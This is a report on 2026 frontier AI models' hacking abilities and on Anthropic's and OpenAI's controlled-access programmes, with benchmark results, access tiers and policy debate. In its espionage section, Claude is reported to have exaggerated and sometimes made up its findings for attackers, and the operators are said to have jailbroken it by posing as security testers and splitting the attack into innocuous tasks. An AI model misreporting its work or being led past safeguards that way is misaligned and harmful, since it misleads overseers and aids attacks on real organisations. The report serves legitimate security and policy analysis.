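# Controlled access to cyber-capable AI models and the gaps in existing rules

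## What AI models can now do in attack and defence

Frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, have become good at breaking into computers. They find flaws in widely used software, write code to exploit them, and carry an attack through a network with little human help. Defenders want the same skills, since whoever finds a flaw can also help repair it. Most rules on software security and AI development predate these models. Since April 2026, companies and governments have filled the gap mainly with controlled access, in which only approved or verified users get a model, or they get it with fewer restrictions than everyone else. Whether controlled access makes sense depends a good deal on what the models can do, which is easy to overstate and changed several times during 2026.

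### From a flaw to an intrusion

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the system should not allow. Many begin as ordinary mistakes. For example, a programmer might reserve memory for 100 characters but forget to check whether the user has typed 150, so the extra characters overwrite neighbouring memory. An attacker who discovers this flaw can at first only crash the program. To take control of it, the attacker needs an exploit, which is code or a sequence of steps that uses the vulnerability. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, makes the same distinction. In its usage, a "proof of concept" shows that a bug can be reached but does not establish whether anyone could do harm with it.

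A working exploit gets the attacker into one machine, often an unimportant one. From there the attacker collects passwords and keys and uses them to log in to other machines, until they reach one with the data or administrator's rights they want. Security specialists call this lateral movement. Many intrusions don't need a clever exploit. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) attributes most successful break-ins to basic failings, and the AI-assisted campaigns seen so far to unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services.

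A patch is a software change that removes a vulnerability, but it protects a system only after someone installs it. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch exists. An "N-day" has a patch but remains dangerous to everyone who has yet to install it. AI models now perform every step of an attack, from finding the flaw to taking over the network, in at least some settings. Their performance and the quality of the evidence vary from step to step.

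### Exploit writing

Testers used to count a crash in the target software as success, but that stopped being useful for telling strong models apart. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, observed that the two leading models of April 2026 scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare them.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) scores models on a graded scale instead of a single pass mark. It uses 41 known bugs in V8, the component of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript in web pages. V8 runs on billions of devices and has several layers of defence. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for a bug of this kind, even one it has already fixed. For each bug, the model under test receives the source code, a short description and the patch, but no example of an attack. It then has 300 turns, each consisting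 of one round of reasoning and one use of a tool.

The ladder has 16 rungs in five groups. At the bottom, the model only has to run the faulty lines of code. Next it has to trigger the bug, for instance by crashing the faulty version with an input that the repaired version handles. It then has to read and write memory in a controlled way inside V8's sandbox, a fenced-off region meant to keep a bug from touching the rest of the program. Higher up, it has to read and write memory outside the sandbox, and at the top it has to run code of its own choosing. Lee and Brumley check all of this automatically. For the top rung, the grading program issues a random string, and the exploit has to rename the program's main thread to that string, which JavaScript has no legitimate way to do. The exploit has to succeed in all three randomised rounds, so it can't rely on a memorised memory address.

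In May 2026, the eight publicly available models in the study reached the faulty code on nearly every bug. None ran its own code under the standard conditions, though OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so on one bug when Lee and Brumley tested it inside OpenAI's coding tool. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, ran its own code on 18 of the 41 bugs, at an average cost of about $204 per attempt.

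Those results were out of date by July, when the leading American models averaged 20 bugs out of 41 and an overall score of 76.2%. The Decoder reported these figures from a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify). CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, said the testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards. Safeguards are measures that stop a deployed model from helping with harmful tasks, such as trained refusals and account monitoring. The July figures therefore measure what the models can do, and an ordinary customer would have got less out of them.

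In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. The previous model had scored 78.5%, according to the commentator Alex Goryachev. Under OpenAI's scoring, 100% means that Astra ran its own code in each of the 41 test environments within five attempts. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the testing and safety document published with the model, gives a good reason to doubt the score. In one task, Astra received the patch for a 2023 vulnerability but failed to exploit that vulnerability. It then attacked the same program through a 2024 vulnerability that it could recall without help. Tests that use old bugs may therefore partly measure memory.

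OpenAI rebuilt the benchmark with vulnerabilities that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra scored 39% on this new set, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release. This lower score is the better guide to how Astra handles unfamiliar flaws. Astra still found two zero-days during the test and used them in its exploits. Anthropic also had a model at this level. The same month, it described Claude Mythos 5.1 as substantially better than its Claude Opus 5 on ExploitBench and almost every other cyber test it reported.

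On ExploitBench, a model starts from a flaw that somebody else has found. OpenAI also set Astra to find its own flaws in a widely used browser and in an operating system's kernel, the core program that controls the machine. This was internal use, which means a developer's own use of a model, released or not, for testing, research or work. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. Astra had the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. After 29 hours it had a chain of exploits that ran code outside the browser's sandbox, on a build that turned out to lack some of the finished product's protections. It took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In less than 12 hours, it also produced a kernel exploit that raised an ordinary user's rights to those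 of the system itself. OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed the "Critical" capability threshold in the company's safety policy. A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which a company or government requires extra safeguards or review.

Irregular, an outside security company, reached a more reserved verdict in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It judged that attackers could use the model to do meaningful damage to real systems, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's main suite, against 34 for its predecessor, but none of the seven hardest. Its successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. Irregular's findings are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's browser and kernel results. OpenAI may have let the model work longer and with more agents, or the two companies may define "hardened"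 differently. Outsiders cannot tell, because OpenAI has sensibly withheld the product names and configurations to protect systems that may still be unpatched.

### A whole attack, and how fast the scores have risen

To measure what AI models can do after an exploit gives them access to one machine, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The network has about 20 machines in four segments, and the attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the entire network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that the attack would take a human about 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and works without human help until it finishes or uses up its text budget. A full run with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost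 roughly $85, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

In March 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, summarised eighteen months of AI progress on a simulated attack of this sort. According to its figures, given in Woodward and Rogoyski, the best public models had gone from almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, though none finished it. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model eighteen months earlier, and a full attempt cost about £65. The NCSC also found the models noisy, which made their attacks fairly easy to detect.

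Within weeks, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI ran the test as a pre-release evaluation, meaning testing by a government or outside body before the developer releases a model. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, which AISI had built around industrial equipment and which no model had solved before. By July, the leading American models averaged 28.5 of the 32 steps, and the strongest of them finished six or seven times in ten, so this test can measure little further improvement. Scores also rose on Irregular's separate suite of long attacks. In September, OpenAI reported that Astra had solved nine of the suite's ten challenges at least once, compared with six for its predecessor.

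AISI tracks progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models doubled every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

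How far they overshot is unclear. Only six tasks in the suite take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the suite cannot be used to find the upper limit of its ability. Human completion times were measured for few of those six. AISI also sets a low limit on how much text the models can use, to keep old and new results comparable, which understates the newer models' abilities. The estimated doubling time before Mythos Preview changes little when any single model is left out, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI derives a similar figure, 4.2 months, from software engineering tests by METR, a research non-profit.

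A much bigger limitation is that no security team defends either of AISI's networks or watches the traffic, and models are not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has a way in. It is building tests with active monitoring and response, and given the NCSC's remark about noise, models could score considerably lower on them.

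### An espionage campaign run largely by a model

Real victims have had defenders of varying quality, and one attack on such victims using AI is well documented. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group that the company describes as sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025, spent ten days mapping it while banning the accounts involved, and disclosed it that November.

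The operators picked the targets. Software they had built around Claude then split each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, that looked legitimate individually. The operators also told Claude that they worked for real security firms and that it was taking part in defensive testing. This was a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works for a whole class of harmful tasks. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude spent one to four hours scanning the target, finding a flaw, writing the exploit and exploring the systems behind it, while the human operators spent two to ten minutes on review and approval.

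Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work over the whole campaign. The human operators decided when to move from reconnaissance to attack, whether to use the stolen credentials and which data to take. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It also found that Claude frequently exaggerated its results and occasionally made them up. Claude reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its output.

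Most of this account rests on Anthropic's evidence alone, and the company could see only the use of its own model. The percentage also measures labour and is little guide to skill. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source tools, and the novelty was the volume of work, which peaked at several operations a second. A handful of successes from 30 targets is not an alarming rate, but the campaign took place half a year before Mythos Preview, so it is a poor guide to the limits of current models. Anthropic responded in part by improving its classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those flagged as harmful.

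### The same skill in defence

Anthropic's report also addresses why anyone should keep releasing models that attackers can use like this. The company argues that defenders need the same abilities, and its own investigators used Claude to analyse the data from the campaign. Security specialists call these abilities dual use because they serve both attackers and defenders. Searching for a browser flaw involves the same work whether the person requesting it plans to exploit the flaw or report it. After the browser and kernel tests, OpenAI had Astra write up the vulnerabilities and draft patches, and sent the findings to the maintainers.

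The evidence on defence is thinner and consists mostly of case studies. AISI staff spent two weeks using frontier models to look for configuration errors in a test copy of their own research platform, and found and fixed several real ones. Officials running a similar trial for the UK government cautioned that tests in synthetic environments give a limited understanding of real-world use. The same caution applies to the attack scores, but it matters more for defence, because a defender has to deal with every serious flaw in the systems they look after, while an attacker who fails can try another target.

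Finding a flaw first helps the defender only if a repair reaches the affected machines in time. In coordinated disclosure, the usual procedure, the finder reports the vulnerability privately to the software's maintainers and delays publication so that they can fix it. Once released, the patch can help attackers target machines that haven't installed it, because it shows which lines of code were wrong. ExploitBench tests this by giving a model the patch and requiring it to work back to an attack. When Mythos Preview succeeded, it typically needed between 110 and 200 turns. A hospital that installs updates once a quarter remains exposed until the next installation, and the risk grows as models make it easier to turn a patch into an exploit.

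Much therefore depends on who has the strongest models first, and for how long. If the people who maintain browsers, operating systems and power grids have them some months before attackers do, they can find and repair many of the flaws that attackers would otherwise use. AISI describes this as preparation time, which lasts until models of similar ability become available without the same safeguards. Controlled access is an attempt to create and use that time. It can work only if the approved users include the people who can repair the software, and everyone else installs the fixes before that time runs out.

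### Two families of rules

Rules for software makers and operators are meant to make companies fix flaws in their products and secure the systems they run. The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme, which AISI recommends as protection against common online threats, is a modest example for operators. Rules for AI developers are meant to make the companies that build the most capable models look for dangerous abilities in them and limit the harm those abilities could cause.

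## Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Instead, about fifty organisations would get access to find and fix flaws in their own software and in open-source software that others depend on. Anthropic named the arrangement Project Glasswing.

### The evidence for holding the model back

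Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, report that the company did not explicitly train it to break into computers. They say the skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. If they are right, any developer that makes a model much better at programming is likely to make it much better at hacking too.

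In a few weeks of testing, Anthropic's staff used the model to find thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and allowed an attacker to crash a machine just by connecting to it. Engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one the next morning. The exploits worried Anthropic most. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) gives the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks as a main reason for the restriction.

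The clearest comparison with an earlier model comes from Firefox. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model at the time, exploited a set of known flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. According to the model's system card, almost all of them relied on the same two bugs, and the test version lacked the browser's sandbox and other defences. The total therefore overstates how many ways into Firefox the model found. When the testers removed those two bugs, Mythos Preview still did better than its predecessors.

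Outsiders could check little of this in April. More than 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, so Anthropic could not responsibly describe them. It instead published cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a document. When Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had that text in April. Until then, outsiders cannot use the hash to judge the quality of the document's contents, and Carlini and colleagues concede that some of their claims are hard to verify.

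The system card states that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, did not require it to hold the model back. Anthropic used its own judgement and could reverse the decision the same way.

### What the partners got

Eleven organisations joined Anthropic at the launch: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, the chip companies NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network and security companies Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) also mentions, without naming them, more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

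Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for its own model. After that, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations, which would have to deal with many of the findings.

The terms limited partners to defensive cybersecurity. They could search their own code and open-source projects for flaws, examine compiled programs without the source code, and run penetration tests, which are simulated attacks with the owner's permission. They could not use Mythos Preview as a general coding assistant, although it was better at that than any model on sale. Anthropic monitored partners' work within those limits but did not block it. Its classifiers sorted suspicious requests into three groups: those that almost never have an innocent purpose, such as writing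 a computer worm; exploit development, which sometimes has one; and vulnerability searches, which usually have one. Anthropic planned to block the first group and most of the second in models for the general public. Partners could make all three kinds of request, so safety depended on Anthropic having picked the right partners.

### The case for a head start

Anthropic's reasoning, spread over several announcements, runs as follows.

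1. The capability is dual use. Anthropic cannot sell the skill of patching flaws without the skill of exploiting them.
2. Rivals will match it. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and some might release them without safeguards. Withholding Mythos Preview for ever would not keep the capability from attackers.
3. Defenders need time. Somebody has to confirm each flaw, write a patch and get users to install it, all of which takes longer than finding the flaw.
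4. So the organisations that maintain the most widely used software should get the model first and repair what they can before such models become common.

Carlini and colleagues support this with the history of fuzzers, programs that feed huge amounts of random input to software and watch for crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people feared, but they are now among defenders' most important tools. Carlini and colleagues expect AI models to go the same way eventually, after a dangerous transition. The security engineer Niels Provos draws the opposite lesson from this history in APNIC Blog's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026). He argues that every defensive tool of the past 25 years set off this debate, and that the answer each time was to give the tool to defenders. The history supports Provos better, since nobody restricted the leading fuzzers to a select group. But fuzzers only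 find crashes, and turning a crash into an attack still took an expert, whereas Mythos Preview can do that part too.

The second step is a problem for the argument, because a head start is worth less the faster rivals catch up, and they seem to have caught up fast. By July, the leading American models scored slightly higher on ExploitBench, on average, than Mythos Preview had in May. That average may include newer Anthropic models, so it doesn't show when a rival caught up, but 6 to 12 months looks like an overestimate.

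Anthropic tied the end of the restriction to safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, not to a number of patches. It planned to try these safeguards first on a less capable Opus model. On 22 May, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model. On 2 June, it repeated that it had not yet developed them. On 9 June, it declared its safeguards robust enough and released a model of the same class to the public. Final testing may explain the change, but neither June announcement gives a pass mark that outsiders could use to judge it.

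This condition also fits badly with the argument for a head start, which is that software takes time to repair. Most of the flaws Anthropic reported to open-source maintainers were still unpatched in late May. Releasing the model anyway makes sense if the safeguards hold, but if they fail, attackers get the model while the flaws are still there.

### From fifty partners to an application form

Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the original fifty or so partners, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June. Many came from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, which the first group had barely covered. Anthropic looked for organisations whose code, if attacked, could cause a catastrophe, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security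 requirements before it got the model. The Financial Times reported that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, far more than the two hundred or so partners in the project.

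A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards that pass risky requests to a weaker model. It released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the cyber safeguards lifted, to the Glasswing partners at less than half the price of Mythos Preview. Anthropic now required 30-day retention of all traffic on both models so that it could look for attacks spread over many requests. A US export-control order soon interrupted access to both.

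In August, Anthropic began sharing the model's findings more widely than the model itself. Business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code through Claude Security, which returns a list of flaws and suggested fixes but gives customers no direct use of the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also announced that security companies would build Mythos 5 into their products and that Anthropic would offer $35 million in credits for work on open-source security. This avoids part of the dual-use problem, because companies can get help repairing their own code without access to a model that could attack other people's.

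Anthropic then began accepting open applications for the model itself on 6 October. It already ran a Cyber Verification Program, which relaxed safeguards on its less capable models for security professionals. It extended the programme to Mythos 5.1 and divided it into three tiers, all of which also cover the newer Mythos 5.2.

| Tier | Work it is meant for | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
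|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations only | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids or interbank transfers | Organisations only | Up to 25 | None |

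An independent researcher or open-source maintainer can now apply for a Mythos model with a government photo ID and a description of their work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires more from applicants who want to do offensive security work. For example, a penetration-testing firm has to show a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a vulnerability. The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access, the tier to which Anthropic moved the existing Glasswing members. Some uses are banned for everyone, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data.

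Access has changed more since April than the numbers reflect. Anthropic used to pick organisations and let them do nearly any defensive work. Now almost anyone in security can apply, and Anthropic loosens the safeguards according to the work each applicant has shown they do.

### Access through a contractor

A handful of members of a private online forum gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview on the day it was announced, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Fortune (2026) adds that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group located the model partly by using information that hackers had taken from another company. When Bloomberg reported the access two weeks later, the group was still using the model regularly, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said that it was investigating a report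 of access through a vendor's systems. It had found no evidence that its own core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

An earlier leak, before the launch, exposed a draft of Anthropic's announcement through human error and a misconfigured publishing system, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Neither leak required anything like the cyber skills that made Mythos Preview worth restricting.

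A list of approved partners doesn't show how many people can reach a model. Every vendor that handles it adds its own staff, passwords and computers, which Anthropic's vetting of Apple or Cisco does not secure. Monitoring may not have helped much either, because Anthropic's classifiers screened for cyber misuse and would have flagged little from intruders who used the model for other things. The damage was limited because, as far as anyone has reported, the group could use the model but had no copy of it. Anthropic could cut off the group's access, but it could not have stopped the group from using stolen parameters.

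The October rules are stricter about people and devices. For the two higher tiers, organisations need background checks, phishing-resistant logins and computers under their own control. But organisations mostly confirm for themselves that these measures are in place, and Defense Access users face lighter requirements.

### Who decides, and who profits

Under Glasswing, a private company decided whose software got the best available inspection. Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, objected within days to putting "a critical defensive capability behind a single API", meaning one company's interface. All eleven launch partners are based in the United States, but their products are used worldwide, so a repaired browser protects people in any country once they update it. A company that wrote its own hospital or payroll software and wasn't on the list got no such protection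 for that software.

Anthropic responded by choosing partners according to how many people depend on them, adding organisations abroad, and suggesting that an independent body with public and private members might take over in the medium term. These measures address who benefits reasonably well but do less to change who decides on access. In October, Anthropic was still admitting members and reserved the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it saw violations of its policies. The US government's role in the top tier adds a public check, though this may not reassure organisations in other countries, such as a power company in Brazil.

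The partners also stood to gain commercially. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco all sell security products, and for months they had a tool that many of their competitors could not buy. The ban on other uses stopped partners from using the model for ordinary product development, and Anthropic shared some of the software built around it with other customers from May. But the August arrangement, under which chosen security companies put Mythos 5 into their own products, made the advantage more direct. The October programme is a better remedy, since any security firm can apply to use the models on behalf of its clients. Anthropic also gained publicity and a group of very large customers who had learned to work with its most expensive model.

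That publicity adds to the suspicion that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. Calling a model "too dangerous to release" is good advertising, and the announcement put the most dramatic findings first. One of its three main examples, a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, is not critical by Anthropic's own account. Outside testers found that the model could not break out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox by any new method. When Anthropic and outside security firms checked a large sample of the flaws that Mythos Preview had rated as serious in open-source software, about nine in ten were real, but only 62% were that serious.

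Even so, the main claim holds up. AISI, which has no product to sell, called the model a step up over previous frontier models, and the model was the first to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company. Anthropic may well have welcomed the attention, but that doesn't affect whether the model can write exploits, and the company published most of the unflattering details itself.

### Can weaker models find the same flaws?

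A more serious objection is that the restriction was pointless because cheap, public models could already do the same work. Several people tested this within weeks, mostly on two flaws from Anthropic's announcement. One, in the server operating system FreeBSD, lets an outsider take complete control of a machine. It is fairly simple, as the code copies too much data into too small a space. The other, the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, is much subtler and depends on how the system compares very large numbers.

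Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, gave eight cheap models the faulty FreeBSD function without the surrounding code, along with an explanation of where its data came from. All eight spotted the flaw, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens. On the OpenBSD function, only one of the eight recovered the full chain of reasoning, and another declared the code robust. After a reader's challenge, Fort ran six models three times each on the repaired FreeBSD code. In 12 of the 18 runs, the model reported a vulnerability that was no longer there. A tool with that error rate would overwhelm maintainers with false reports. Fort says his tests do not show that open models can find and exploit the flaw from start to finish.

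The obvious weakness is that someone had already located the flawed code. Semgrep, another company that sells code-scanning tools, therefore gave five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the whole file containing each flaw (*Needles and haystacks*, 2026). Each model had eight tries per file, and none described either flaw correctly. GPT-5.4 came closest, identifying the right FreeBSD function and part of the problem in two runs. The models did much better when given only the relevant function, and Opus 4.6 worked out the complete OpenBSD flaw in one of eight tries.

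*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes Semgrep's result and concludes that Fort's work should not change anyone's view of Mythos. That conclusion is too strong. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, for just under $20,000 in total, and this flaw was the most critical they found. Eight failures by a public model are very weak evidence of what it would find in a thousand attempts. Neither company tested Mythos Preview alongside the other models, so nobody has shown how large the gap is under equal conditions.

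AISLE then built a tool that searches a codebase systematically, with no human choosing the snippets. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the tool detected the FreeBSD flaw repeatedly, even with very small models, but does not state how much code each model searched. When the blogger clearbluejar ran the tool on a whole FreeBSD subsystem, it at first appeared to miss the flaw with both models tried.

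Provos offers the best evidence that discovery does not require a restricted model. Provos, who had added the faulty code to OpenBSD in November 1998, built a workflow in which one AI agent directs several others and keeps a written journal of what they have tried. With it, the public model Sonnet 4.6 identified the old flaw by reading the code, and Opus 4.6 later reproduced the crash on a running system with some manual steering. This part proves little, because Provos knew what he was looking for. But he then used the improved workflow on other projects and found flaws that nobody had reported. The open-weight model GLM 5.1 found one that had been in a widely used library for 18 years, and wrote a test that confirmed it. A run cost $30 to $150 with Anthropic's public models, and about as much as the cheaper of those with GLM 5.1. Provos still needed a stronger model and his own expertise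 to establish how serious the library flaw was, and a smaller open model could not run the workflow at all.

These tests mainly measure how well models find flaws, while Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview largely because of its ability to exploit them. The evidence for a gap between Mythos Preview and other models is much stronger for exploitation. None of Fort's models came up with the trick Mythos Preview used to fit its FreeBSD attack into the available space, and he didn't run the alternatives they proposed. The gap is one of degree, since Anthropic later found that its public models can also build exploits when their safeguards are off, but fewer of them.

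Keeping flaw-finding from the public therefore achieves little, and it hurts defenders who are not on any access list. Controlling who can build exploits achieves more, at least until other models catch up. Anthropic's October tiers roughly match this. Access for checking a reported flaw requires an ID and takes about two days, while access for exploit development requires proof of a professional record. Carlini and colleagues had told everyone left out of Glasswing in April not to wait for Mythos Preview, because Opus 4.6, which anyone could buy, had found serious flaws almost everywhere the researchers looked.

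## OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and companies' own risk thresholds

OpenAI takes applications for access to its cyber model instead of inviting partners. In April 2026, while Anthropic was working with its first fifty or so partners, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 tuned for defensive security work, and opened it to thousands of developers, according to Neowin's *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense*. The programme behind it, Trusted Access for Cyber, relaxes a model's safeguards for people who have shown who they are and what they plan to do. It is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of security products.

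### How a defender gets in

Individuals apply through their own ChatGPT accounts. They must be at least 18, pay for a plan and secure the account before OpenAI will check their identity. A company's administrator submits a single application for the company, and governments use a separate form. OpenAI may ask an organisation about its security skills, the defensive work it plans and the account it will use. OpenAI then weighs identity, risk, intended use and, more vaguely, the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity in general. Signing a contract with OpenAI does not guarantee approval.

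After OpenAI approves an organisation, an account administrator still has to enable access for particular users or projects, and the users then have to switch it on for their requests. They may use it only for internal security work, on systems that they own or have permission to test. Security firms that want to use the models for their clients join a separate scheme, which OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* calls the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike are among the companies that can use the models for clients.

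### What each tier unlocks

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels of access available in May. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Approved defenders got the same model with fewer refusals, for work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking patches. A smaller group that protects critical infrastructure could also try GPT-5.5-Cyber, which would help with penetration tests. OpenAI had trained this model mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5.

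Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, but OpenAI sold the public a model with much the same capabilities as its restricted one and relied on safeguards to keep most customers from using the dangerous capabilities. Anyone who finds a universal jailbreak for the public model can therefore largely bypass the access list.

In August OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue offers general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the system-level guardrails, which sit outside the model and screen requests. Red adds models trained for security work, beginning with GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how often models completed requests for advanced work, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits together. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%, GPT-5.5-Cyber 57.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 1.5%. Blue access raised Sol's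 rate only to 2%, because the model itself still refuses when the outer guardrails are gone. The test provides little information about Blue's value for everyday defensive work, since OpenAI built it from advanced requests.

GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol at turning known flaws into exploits on the ExploitGym benchmark, but Sol did better on ExploitBench under the standard conditions. GPT-5.6-Cyber's vulnerability reports were also sometimes shorter and less detailed than Sol's.

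The next restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, was a bigger advance in skill. *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the model, introduced on 5 November, reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities in OpenAI's tests and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same research tools. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) says OpenAI gave it to a small number of customers first because of concern that it could supercharge cyberattacks in the wrong hands.

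At the end of November, the terms for the main models were as follows. "Reduced" means fewer refusals, not none.

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced | Reduced |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard, unless the organisation also has Red | Reduced |
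| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced, with separate approval |

Only organisations can apply for Red, although OpenAI offered it to approved individuals in August. An independent researcher with Blue access therefore gets no extra help from the strongest models. OpenAI had planned to extend advanced work with Astra to Blue soon after the model's release, but was still working on that three months later.

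### A hospital checks its patch

Suppose a hospital runs a patient portal built with React, a common toolkit for websites. In December 2025, React's maintainers disclosed a critical vulnerability that let outsiders run their own code on some servers. The hospital's security team has installed the patch and wants to confirm that the attack no longer works. OpenAI has published its models' answers to requests about this flaw, so we can see how the team's request might be handled at each of the May levels.

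If the team doesn't have approval and asks for a working exploit, it gets a warning or an offer of something milder, such as a script that checks which version the server runs. A version check is enough for many hospitals, but it doesn't prove that the patch reached every copy of the faulty component.

With Trusted Access, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on. The team can then test whether the exploit works on an old copy of the portal and fails on a patched one. But when the team asks GPT-5.5 to attack the live portal, it declines and suggests checks that don't involve an exploit. GPT-5.5-Cyber agrees to the live attack and builds a tool for it, although in OpenAI's example the model tried the tool only on a local test server.

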